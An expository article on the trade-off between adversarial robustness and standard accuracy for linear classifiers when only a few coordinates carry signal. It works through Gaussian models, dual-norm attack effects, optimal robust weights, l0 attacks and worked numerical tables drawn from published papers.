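# Adversarial robustness and standard accuracy of linear classifiers when few coordinates carry signal

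## Linear classifiers, sparse signals and bounded attacks

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. For an input x with d coordinates and a weight vector w, the score is w·x, and the classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Standard accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unaltered inputs. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep the correct prediction when someone deliberately alters the input within a stated limit, called the attack budget, ε. A classifier can be accurate but not robust when inputs have many coordinates and only a few carry information about the class. The size of this gap depends mostly on how the classifier distributes its weight across the coordinates.

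### Where the question came from

Interest in the question began when Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks with excellent test results misclassify some images that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. These altered images are called adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even a plain linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Earlier explanations had attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier, using logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction worst for the classifier.

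The linear explanation has held up less well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave between an image and its adversarial version, and found more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one. Theorems about linear classifiers therefore don't automatically apply to deep networks. Linear models are still useful to study because their standard and adversarial error rates have exact formulas.

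### Two models of sparse data

Most of the cases use the two-class Gaussian model, which Schmidt and colleagues brought into this field in 2018. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, so the data form two clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. The vector μ is k-sparse if at most k of its d entries are non-zero. For example, k might be 10 and d 10,000.

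A signal coordinate is one where μ is non-zero, so its average differs between the classes. It is a weak coordinate if that difference is small compared with the attack budget. A noise coordinate is one where μ is zero. If Σ is diagonal, the noise in different coordinates is independent, and a noise coordinate carries no information about the label. But if Σ makes a noise coordinate correlated with a signal coordinate, the noise coordinate can help cancel the noise in the signal coordinate.

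In this model the classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies a limiting case without overlap. The first coordinate equals yr/2, where r is the distance between the classes, and the remaining d − 1 coordinates are pure noise.

In the second model, the input is drawn first, from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions with no class structure, and the label is the sign of a linear score θ*·x. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies this model. When the true weight vector θ* is sparse, its non-zero entries mark the signal coordinates. The classifier with weights θ* makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but many inputs lie very close to its decision boundary because the true score is normally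 distributed around zero.

### What an attack does to the score

An attacker who knows w adds a change δ to the input. Since w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ, the score shifts by w·δ regardless of x, so the attacker can use the same δ on every input of a class. The attacker makes w·δ as negative as the budget allows if the label is +1, and as positive as the budget allows if it is −1.

An ℓ∞ attack can change each coordinate by at most ε. The worst such attack moves each coordinate j by ε in the direction that lowers the score y(w·x). This lowers the score by ε|wⱼ| per coordinate and by ε‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attack instead bounds the Euclidean length of δ by ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score then drops by at most ε‖w‖₂, and the attacker achieves this drop by moving x in the direction of −yw. An ℓ1 attack bounds the sum of the absolute changes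 by ε, so the attacker does best to change only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the score drops by ε‖w‖∞. In general, the worst attack lowers the score by exactly ε‖w‖dual, where the dual norm ‖w‖dual is the largest value of w·δ over all δ whose attack norm is at most 1.

Dimension affects robustness through the ℓ1 norm. A classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each has an ℓ2 norm of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1 but an ℓ1 norm of 100. For a classifier with a single nonzero weight of 1, both norms are 1. With a budget of ε = 0.05, the two classifiers compare as follows.

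| Attack | Drop in score | One weight of 1 | 10,000 weights of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε‖w‖₁ | 0.05 | 5 |
| ℓ2 | ε‖w‖₂ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 | ε‖w‖∞ | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The ℓ∞ attack then moves the spread-out classifier's score by 5 standard deviations and the other classifier's by 0.05. Under ℓ1 attacks the spread-out classifier is the more robust of the two, so putting small weights on many coordinates is a weakness only against certain kinds of attack. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that, under ℓ∞ attacks, the drop in score grows linearly with the dimension if the average size of the weights is fixed.

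*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports the same norm for two linear classifiers on a two-class version of MNIST. Ordinary training produced a classifier with ‖w‖₁ = 41.08 that classified 14.95% of attacked test images correctly. Adversarial training reduced the norm to 13.69 and raised accuracy on attacked images to 74.65%.

### Standard risk and robust risk

With Gaussian data the two error rates follow in a few lines. The product y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and variance w'Σw, where w' is the transpose of w. The prediction is wrong when this product falls to zero or below. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the probability of an error on unaltered inputs is

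standard risk = 1 − Φ( w·μ / √(w'Σw) ).

An attack can produce a wrong prediction whenever y(w·x) is no larger than the drop ε‖w‖dual. The probability that some allowed attack makes the prediction differ from the label is therefore

robust risk = 1 − Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖dual) / √(w'Σw) ).

In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) state the second formula for every attack set that is convex and symmetric about the origin, and credit it to Bhagoji and colleagues. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes neither risk, so only the direction of w matters. The lowest standard risk over all directions is 1 − Φ(√(μ'Σ⁻¹μ)). *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also derives this expression for the same data model.

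In these formulas, a noise coordinate contributes nothing to w·μ. If the noise is independent, putting weight on such a coordinate increases w'Σw and cannot reduce the dual norm, so both risks rise as long as the numerators are positive. With independent noise and balanced classes, the exact robust optimum therefore puts no weight on pure noise coordinates. If a classifier does put weight on them, the usual cause is correlated features, a small sample or the training method.

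Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, measured in the attack's own norm, every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least one half. This is because w·μ is at most ‖μ‖ × ‖w‖dual by the definition of the dual norm, so the numerator of the robust risk cannot be positive. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains an early, related result that any linear classifier with small standard risk has little robustness when the class means lie close together. For ℓ∞ attacks, ‖μ‖ is the largest absolute entry of μ, so adding smaller entries does not raise the ε at which the bound takes effect.

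Dan and colleagues illustrate this with two mean vectors of equal length. Let Σ be the identity matrix and, to put numbers on their example, let d = 10,000 and ε = 0.06. One mean vector has 0.06 in every coordinate, and the other has 6 in the first coordinate and zero elsewhere. Both have Euclidean length 6, and in both cases the best standard risk is below one in a hundred million. With the spread-out mean, an ℓ∞ attacker can subtract 0.06 from every coordinate of each +1 input and add 0.06 to every coordinate of each −1 input. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at the origin, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. With the concentrated mean, the same attack budget only reduces the useful distance from 6 to 5.94, and the robust risk stays below one in a hundred million.

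Minimising robust risk is generally harder than minimising standard risk. Choosing the most probable label at each input separately minimises standard risk. An attack can move an input to a neighbouring point, so the label chosen at one point affects the robust risk at others. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, give an example with three normally distributed classes in a row, which make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the population. The middle class is the most probable at the centre, but a classifier that never predicts it has lower robust risk than one that does.

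The restriction to linear classifiers cannot fully explain the conflict between standard and robust risk. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy is lost because the family of classifiers is too simple. But for two Gaussian classes with independent, equal noise and ℓ2 attacks, Dobriban and colleagues proved that a linear classifier attains the lowest robust risk among all classifiers. This classifier also attains the lowest standard risk when the classes are balanced, but no classifier attains both minima when they are unbalanced.

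### Excess robust risk and boundary error

Papers use "excess risk" and "adversarial risk" for different quantities, and a number quoted for one can be badly wrong for another. The excess robust risk, which Dan and colleagues study, is the robust risk of a classifier minus the lowest robust risk any classifier can reach. It measures how much a better choice of classifier could still gain. The boundary error is the probability that an input is classified correctly but an allowed attack changes the prediction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced it under this name, together with the identity

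robust risk = standard risk + boundary error.

An example shows how boundary error differs from excess robust risk. Let μ be 2 in the first coordinate and zero elsewhere, let Σ be the identity, and let an ℓ∞ attacker have ε = 0.5. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a standard risk of 1 − Φ(2), or 2.3%, and a robust risk of 1 − Φ(1.5), or 6.7%. Its boundary error is the difference, 4.4%, but its excess robust risk is zero because no classifier has a lower robust risk in this setting. A classifier that always predicts +1 has zero boundary error because no attack changes its prediction, but it is wrong half the time, so its excess robust risk is 43 percentage points.

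Zhang and colleagues also bound the robust risk minus the lowest *standard* risk, which can stay above zero even for the best robust classifier. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) use "adversarial risk" to mean only the extra error an attack causes relative to a base classifier, such as human vision, and they count only attacks that leave the base classifier's label unchanged. Their quantity is close to the boundary error but excludes some attacks.

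### Consistent attacks

A consistent attack leaves the true label, or the true score, unchanged. This restriction matters most in the second data model. If θ* has length 1 and an ℓ2 attacker has a budget of 0.1, an attack can move about 8% of inputs across the true boundary, and researchers disagree about whether errors on those inputs should count against a classifier. The robust risk of Dan and colleagues counts every attack within the budget and keeps the original label fixed.

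The two papers that restrict attacks do so in nearly opposite ways. Clarysse and colleagues require attacks to preserve the true label. Their main attack changes only the signal coordinate, by less than r/2, and lowers the score by ε|w₁|. Donhauser and colleagues require attacks to leave the true score unchanged, so δ must be orthogonal to θ*. If θ* has a single non-zero entry, such an attack can change only the noise coordinates, and under an ℓ2 budget it lowers the score by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w on those coordinates. The true classifier is perfectly robust in both set-ups, but weight on noise coordinates increases the score reduction under the second attack and has no effect on it under the first.

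### Learning from samples

So far we have assumed that μ and Σ are known. In practice, a method has to learn from n training samples. Its sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to bring the risk within a given distance of the lowest possible. Dan and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model without assuming sparsity, the smallest excess robust risk a method can guarantee at a fixed level of difficulty is proportional to d/n. Keeping the same guarantee with ten times as many coordinates therefore requires about ten times as many samples.

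Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the training loss after each example has undergone the worst allowed attack. For a linear classifier the inner step has the solution already derived, so with a decreasing loss function L, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), the quantity to minimise is the average over the training samples of

L( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖dual ).

For ℓ∞ attacks, this resembles the common practice of adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty here is inside L, and that it fades once the classifier gets the training examples right by a wide margin.

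## The best robust classifier when the class means are known

A formula gives the classifier with the lowest robust risk for the two-class Gaussian model with balanced classes. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved it in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* for every attack set that is convex and symmetric about the origin, and Dan and colleagues restated it more simply. The formula requires μ and Σ.

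It starts from the attacker's side. An attacker who adds −z to every +1 input and +z to every −1 input moves the class means from ±μ to ±(μ − z). Let z be the allowed shift that brings the two means closest together, with distance measured relative to the noise:

z minimises (μ − z)'Σ⁻¹(μ − z) subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

The optimal robust weights and the lowest robust risk are then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), robust risk = 1 − Φ( √((μ − z)'Σ⁻¹(μ − z)) ).

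When ε = 0, the shift z is zero and the weights are Σ⁻¹μ, the standard optimum. When ε > 0, the robust optimum is the standard optimum for a problem with means ±(μ − z). If ε ≥ ‖μ‖, the attacker can choose z = μ, so every classifier, linear or not, has a robust risk of at least one half. The rest of the discussion of convex attacks assumes ε < ‖μ‖.

### Why a linear rule is optimal

Suppose the attacker always applies this shift z, whatever the classifier. The shifted data then follow two normal distributions with means ±(μ − z) and covariance Σ. No classifier can have a lower error rate on these data than the best standard risk for the two distributions, which is the robust risk in the formula above. An attacker who adapts to the classifier does at least as much damage, so the formula gives a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier, including a neural network.

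The linear classifier with w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) attains this bound. Since z minimises a convex function over a convex set, a small step from z towards any other allowed shift v cannot decrease that function. Differentiating gives w·v ≤ w·z for every allowed v, so z is also the shift that lowers the classifier's score the most, and w·z = ε‖w‖dual. The numerator in the robust risk formula, w·μ − ε‖w‖dual, is therefore w·(μ − z) = w'Σw. Dividing by √(w'Σw) gives √(w'Σw), which equals √((μ − z)'Σ⁻¹(μ − z)).

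Bhagoji and colleagues derived the lower bound using optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. If a +1 input and a −1 input lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point, where a classifier can get at most one of them right. The unavoidable robust risk therefore rises with the share of the two classes that can be matched in such pairs. This argument does not assume Gaussian data, so they also applied it to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks had error rates above the lower bound, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew.

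### Soft-thresholding, rescaling and capping

If Σ is the identity matrix, the optimal weights are μ − z, where z is the allowed shift closest to μ in Euclidean distance. How these weights differ from μ depends on the attack norm.

Under an ℓ∞ attack the budget applies to each coordinate separately. The attacker moves each μⱼ towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if |μⱼ| is smaller than ε. What remains is

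wⱼ = sign(μⱼ) · max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. A weak coordinate with |μⱼ| ≤ ε gets no weight at all, although it would help on unaltered inputs.

Under an ℓ2 attack the closest allowed shift points along μ and has length ε, so

w = (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) μ.

This only rescales μ, so the robust classifier is the same as the standard one.

An ℓ1 attacker has one total budget to divide among the coordinates. Spending a little of it on a coordinate reduces the squared distance between the means in proportion to what is left of that coordinate's mean. The attacker therefore lowers the largest entry first, until it equals the second largest, then lowers both together, and so on. The result caps the entries of μ at a level τ:

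wⱼ = sign(μⱼ) · min(|μⱼ|, τ),

where the amounts cut off, max(|μⱼ| − τ, 0), add up to ε.

For example, when μ = (3, 1, 0, …, 0), the classifier that minimizes standard risk weights the first two coordinates in the ratio 3 to 1 and has a standard risk of 0.078%.

| Attack | Robust weights | Robust risk of these weights | Robust risk of the standard weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 0, …, 0) | 0.54% | 0.57% |
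| ℓ2, ε = 1 | (2.05, 0.68, 0, …, 0) | 1.53% | 1.53% |
| ℓ1, ε = 1 | (2, 1, 0, …, 0) | 1.27% | 1.34% |

The ℓ∞ attack shifts the best classifier's weight towards the strongest coordinate, giving a weight ratio of 5 to 1, while the ℓ1 attack makes the weights more equal, with a ratio of 2 to 1. Larger budgets widen this difference. At ε = 1 the ℓ∞ rule drops the second coordinate, and at ε = 3 the ℓ1 rule gives both coordinates a weight of 0.5. The standard risk rises only slightly here, from 0.078% to 0.085% with the ℓ∞ weights in the table and to 0.087% with the ℓ1 weights. The increase can be much larger if μ has many weak coordinates, because soft-thresholding removes all of them.

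### Noise coordinates get no weight

All three rules leave the zero entries of μ at zero, consistent with the earlier result for independent noise. They do so because the attacker gains nothing by shifting a coordinate whose class means already coincide. For any ℓp attack with p ≥ 1 and any diagonal Σ, setting zⱼ to zero at such a coordinate keeps the shift within budget and removes the term zⱼ²/σⱼ² from the squared distance, where σⱼ² is the variance of coordinate j.

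This argument fails when the noise is correlated, because the distance then also has cross terms. It also fails when μ is estimated from a finite sample, because the estimate is almost never exactly zero on a noise coordinate.

### When one classifier is best at both tasks

The standard weights Σ⁻¹μ and the robust weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z) point in the same direction only if z is proportional to μ. In that case, a single classifier minimizes both the standard and the robust risk. Otherwise, lowering one risk raises the other.

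A sparse mean meets this condition when its signal coordinates all have equal strength. Let k entries of μ equal a or −a, let the rest be zero, and let Σ be the identity. Soft-thresholding reduces every non-zero entry to a − ε in absolute value, capping reduces it to a − ε/k, and rescaling multiplies every entry by the same factor, so none of the three attacks changes the direction of μ. Robust risk still exceeds standard risk. With k = 10 and a = 1, the standard risk is 0.078%. For ε = 0.5, the lowest robust risk is 5.7% under ℓ∞, 0.39% under ℓ2 and 0.13% under ℓ1.

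Bhagoji and colleagues describe a second case, in which the attacker's norm is the one that Σ defines, so the attack budget and the noise have the same shape. The closest shift is then always proportional to μ, and one classifier is optimal at every budget. They attribute the trade-off in other cases to a mismatch between the two norms. The ℓ2 attack with Σ equal to the identity has matching norms.

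When the noise variances are unequal, the ℓ2 ball no longer has the same shape as the noise, even if the noise is independent across coordinates. Solving for z gives weights of the form μⱼ/(σⱼ² + c), where c > 0 grows with the attack budget. These are the weights that would be optimal without an attack if every coordinate's noise variance were larger by c, and the change matters most for coordinates with very little noise. For example, if μ = (1, 0.1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, each coordinate is equally informative on its own, and the standard optimum puts ten times as much weight on the second. Under an ℓ2 budget of about 0.13, the robust optimum weights them equally. It has a robust risk of 18% and a standard risk of 14%, compared with 31% and 8% for the standard optimum.

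### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Dan and colleagues condense the difficulty of a robust classification problem into one number. For ordinary classification the signal-to-noise ratio is 2√(μ'Σ⁻¹μ), the distance between the two class means relative to the noise. Their adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is the same distance after the attacker's best shift:

AdvSNR = 2√((μ − z)'Σ⁻¹(μ − z)).

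The lowest robust risk is 1 − Φ(AdvSNR/2). The lowest standard risk has the same formula, with the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio in place of AdvSNR. When a method has to estimate μ and Σ, the bound on its excess robust risk also depends on AdvSNR.

Two problems with the same ordinary signal-to-noise ratio can have very different adversarial ones. Dan and colleagues' concentrated mean, (6, 0, …, 0), and spread-out mean, (6/√d)(1, …, 1), both have an ordinary ratio of 12. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d, the AdvSNR is 12 − 12/√d for the concentrated mean and zero for the spread-out one, because soft-thresholding sets every coordinate of the latter to zero.

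Other attacks rank the same two means differently. With d = 10,000, the AdvSNR takes these values:

| Attack | Mean (6, 0, …, 0) | Mean (0.06, …, 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 11.94 | 6 |
| ℓ2, ε = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| ℓ1, ε = 3 | 6 | 11.94 |

A ratio of 6 gives a robust risk of 0.13%, and a ratio of 11.94 gives about one error in a billion. Concentrating the signal in one coordinate helps against ℓ∞ attacks and hurts to the same degree against ℓ1 attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks with equal, independent noise, the robust risk depends on μ only through its length.

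### Unbalanced classes

When one class is more common than the other, a trade-off appears even under ℓ2 attacks with Σ equal to the identity. Let π be the share of the +1 class and let q = ln((1 − π)/π). The standard optimum predicts +1 when x·μ exceeds q/2. It therefore asks for stronger evidence before predicting the rarer class. Dobriban and colleagues proved that the robust optimum predicts +1 when

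(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) x·μ > q/2.

The weights still point along μ, so noise coordinates still get no weight. Only the threshold changes, from q/(2‖μ‖₂) to q/(2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)) when measured along μ. The attack shrinks the distance between the classes, which makes each input less informative, so the class shares count for more. As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, the threshold grows without limit, and the classifier ends up always predicting the majority class.

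The fixed-shift argument for balanced classes also proves this result, because the shifted problem is an ordinary unbalanced one with means closer together. Dobriban and colleagues used a different argument that proves more. Among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when extended by ε in every direction. An ℓ2 attack extends the region of misclassified inputs in this way. From these two facts, they showed that for every classifier, some linear classifier with weights μ is no worse on either risk. Varying the threshold of that linear classifier therefore gives the best combinations of standard and robust risk that any method can achieve, whatever its training data or computing power.

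In their example, ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and the +1 class has probability 0.2. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 doubles the optimal threshold from 0.69 to 1.39. These values give the following comparison of error rates.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Robust risk | Unaltered +1 inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (standard optimum) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Threshold 1.39 (robust optimum) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
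| Always predict −1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Under attack, the standard optimum does worse than a classifier that ignores its input. The robust optimum does better than both, but it misclassifies almost two thirds of the minority class even without an attack.

### Attacks that overwrite a few coordinates

All the results so far rely on a convex attack set. The set is not convex for an ℓ0 attack, in which the attacker chooses up to m coordinates of each input and sets them to any values. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) analysed such attacks for balanced classes in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, and mention text classification and malware detection as applications.

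Linear classifiers fail completely here, even with m = 1, because the attacker can reverse the prediction by setting any coordinate with non-zero weight to a large enough value. Delgosha and colleagues put the robust risk of every linear classifier at 1/2. Under their definition, however, 1/2 is the risk of a classifier that always gives the same answer. A classifier with any non-zero weight gets every attacked input wrong, so its risk is 1.

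A sparse signal is vulnerable to this attacker. If μ has k non-zero entries and the noise is independent, an attacker who may change k coordinates can overwrite all the signal coordinates with random numbers. The remaining coordinates carry no information about the label, so no classifier can beat guessing.

The attacker has to change more coordinates when the signal is spread out. Delgosha and colleagues give a strategy that erases the information in a coordinate while changing it only some of the time. If the value lies on the side of zero typical of its true class, the attacker keeps it with probability equal to the other class's density at that value divided by the true class's density, and otherwise replaces it with a random number. The attacker leaves values on the other side of zero unchanged. Afterwards the coordinate has the same distribution in both classes. For a coordinate with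 mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, the probability of a change is 2Φ(|μⱼ|/σⱼ) − 1, or about 0.8|μⱼ|/σⱼ when that ratio is small.

The number of changes this requires therefore depends on the sum of the |μⱼ|/σⱼ. Suppose every σⱼ is 1 and ‖μ‖₂ = 1, which gives a standard risk of 15.9%. If ten equal coordinates carry the signal, ten changes always suffice. If the signal is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each has a mean of 0.01, and the strategy changes about 80 coordinates per input on average. With only ten changes, it could erase about an eighth of the coordinates.

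Delgosha and colleagues designed a non-linear classifier called FilTrun (filtration and truncation) to exploit a spread-out signal. Filtration discards some coordinates in advance. Truncation multiplies each remaining coordinate by its weight, sorts the products, removes the m largest and the m smallest, and adds up the rest. The sign of this sum is the prediction. Truncation removes extreme values that the attacker inserts, and values moderate enough to remain can change the sum only by a limited amount. The truncated sum for the attacked input differs from the untruncated sum for the original input by at most 8m times the largest absolute product |wⱼxⱼ| in the original input.

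When the signal is spread evenly over d coordinates, each product is small, so FilTrun tolerates many changes. As d grows, its robust risk approaches the standard optimum of 15.9% if m stays well below √(d/log d). Once m reaches √d · log d, no classifier does better than guessing in the limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best robust risk therefore jumps from 15.9% to 50% near m = √d. These results describe very large d. For d = 10,000 and a single changed coordinate, the explicit upper bound on FilTrun's robust risk is 61%, so it doesn't guarantee that FilTrun does better than guessing.

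Filtration can remove the most informative coordinate. In one of Delgosha and colleagues' examples, the first entry of μ is d^(−1/3) and all the others are close to d^(−1/2). For d = 1,000,000, these are 0.01 and about 0.001. A large entry produces large products, which weaken the protection from truncation. If FilTrun keeps the first coordinate, its guarantee covers budgets up to roughly d^(1/3), or 100 changes, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. Discarding the coordinate raises this to roughly d^(1/2), or 1,000 changes. Soft-thresholding under an ℓ∞ attack instead keeps the strongest coordinates and removes the weakest.

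The discarded coordinate in this example holds a negligible part of the total signal, so dropping it barely reduces accuracy. Discarding coordinates reduces accuracy substantially in another of the paper's examples, which divides the coordinates into blocks that double in size and hold equal shares of ‖μ‖₂². As the attacker's budget grows, the best classifier has to discard block after block, starting with the strongest coordinates. By the paper's theorem, a budget of about d^(1/4) changes makes it discard coordinates that hold half of ‖μ‖₂². Its error rate then rises from 15.9% to 24% in the limit, including on unaltered inputs.

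Delgosha and colleagues proved that FilTrun's robust risk approaches the optimum as d grows if the noise is independent, but they did not settle the case of correlated noise. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that filtration takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) drops filtration, keeps truncation, and chooses the weights through adversarial training. The robust risk of this method also approaches the optimum as d grows if the noise is independent.

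## One strong coordinate and many weak ones

Soft-thresholding under an ℓ∞ attack drops every weak coordinate. This lowers standard accuracy when there are hundreds or thousands of them, because together they can identify the class better than one strong coordinate does. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used data of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to prove that very high standard accuracy can rule out high robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust risk.

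They wanted to explain why adversarial training can lower a neural network's accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 raised a network's accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 41.93% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.20% to 79.57%. Training on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked images gave 37.56% accuracy on attacked images and 84.72% on unaltered ones.

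### A bound for every classifier

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is a small mean ηy plus independent normal noise of variance 1.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The first coordinate alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a single weak coordinate only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

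An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak coordinate. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, giving them exactly the other class's distribution, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. A change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of the first coordinate, which is +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this problem affects every accurate classifier, linear or not. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for ε ≥ 2η

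robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p).

The proof compares attacked +1 inputs with unaltered −1 inputs. After the attack, the weak coordinates have the same distribution in both groups, so only the first coordinate can distinguish them. It equals +1 with probability p in the attacked group and 1 − p in the unaltered group, and −1 otherwise. Since p is at least one half, any input is at most p/(1 − p) times as likely in the attacked group as in the unaltered one. Predicting +1 is correct for an attacked +1 input but an error for an unaltered −1 input, so a classifier's accuracy on attacked +1 inputs is at most p/(1 − p) times its error rate on unaltered −1 inputs. The same argument works with the classes swapped, and averaging the two results gives the bound.

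With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The bound is tight at δ = 0.05, where it equals 95%, because the classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data cannot help, since the proof covers classifiers chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. If p = 1, the conflict disappears because using the first coordinate alone gives perfect standard and robust accuracy.

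A smaller attack, with ε = η, is enough to move the weak means to zero in both classes, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above p. Under this attack, the averaging classifier is right half the time.

In the model, no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Many researchers assume that such a classifier does exist for real image datasets, and they cite human vision as an example. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, current training methods may still produce models that depend on these patterns.

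### What training finds

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out which classifier a soft-margin support vector machine would learn through ordinary training with unlimited data. This training minimises the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) plus a multiple of ‖w‖₂². They set the multiple so that the optimal w has length 1, and assumed η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. The resulting classifier has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η.

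Ordinary training favours the weak coordinates because their average is more reliable than the first coordinate, which is wrong in at least 2.5% of cases. The weak coordinates are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight. Any two classifiers trained on such data will depend on the same weak coordinates, so an attack designed for one will also work on the other. The paper suggests this may be one reason adversarial examples often transfer between neural networks.

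Adversarial training puts all the weight on the first coordinate, which gives accuracy p with and without the attack as long as ε < 1. Under the attack, putting weight on a weak coordinate lowers the average score and adds noise to it, and both effects increase the loss.

### The trade-off curve in a Gaussian example

In the two-class Gaussian model, the full trade-off between standard and robust accuracy can be calculated. Let μ be 2 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in each of 400 others, let Σ be the identity, and let the attacker have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The squared length of μ is 4 + 400 × 0.01 = 8. The strong coordinate contributes half of this and the weak ones together contribute the other half, so the two groups are equally informative when there is no attack.

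The standard optimum has weights proportional to μ and misclassifies 0.23% of unaltered inputs. With weights equal to μ, its average score for the correct class is 8. The attack lowers this score by 0.1 × (2 + 40) = 4.2 and raises the error rate to 9.0%. The robust optimum gives all 400 weak coordinates zero weight. It misclassifies 2.3% of unaltered inputs and 2.9% of attacked ones.

To find the classifiers in between, give the first coordinate a weight of 1 and every weak coordinate a weight of c. The average score is 2 + 40c, and the attack lowers it by 0.1 + 40c. What remains is 1.9 for every c ≥ 0, because the attack cancels exactly what the weak coordinates add. Their noise remains, however, and raises the standard deviation of the score to √(1 + 400c²). The two risks are therefore

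standard risk = 1 − Φ( (2 + 40c) / √(1 + 400c²) ),

robust risk = 1 − Φ( 1.9 / √(1 + 400c²) ).

| Weight c on each weak coordinate | Standard risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.1 | Budget for which these weights are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 0.100 |
| 0.005 | 1.43% | 2.93% | 0.090 |
| 0.0125 | 0.76% | 3.26% | 0.076 |
| 0.025 | 0.36% | 4.46% | 0.051 |
| 0.0375 | 0.26% | 6.43% | 0.026 |
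| 0.05 | 0.23% | 8.96% | 0 |

No linear classifier does better than this curve on both risks. Replacing unequal weights on the weak coordinates with their average leaves w·μ unchanged, does not increase ‖w‖₁, and reduces the noise. The last column shows that the intermediate classifiers are the robust optima for smaller attacks, so one way to choose a compromise is to optimize for a smaller attack than the expected one.

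A small move away from either end of the curve lowers one risk substantially and raises the other only slightly. At the robust optimum, giving each weak coordinate a weight of 0.0125 removes two thirds of the errors on unaltered inputs and adds only 0.4 percentage points to the robust risk. At the standard optimum, lowering the weak weights from 0.05 to 0.0375 cuts the robust risk by 2.5 points and raises the standard risk by 0.02 points. Neither optimum is therefore a good choice for someone who cares about both risks.

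At ε = 0.2, twice the weak mean, the standard optimum misclassifies 56% of attacked inputs, which is worse than guessing, while the robust optimum misclassifies 3.6%.

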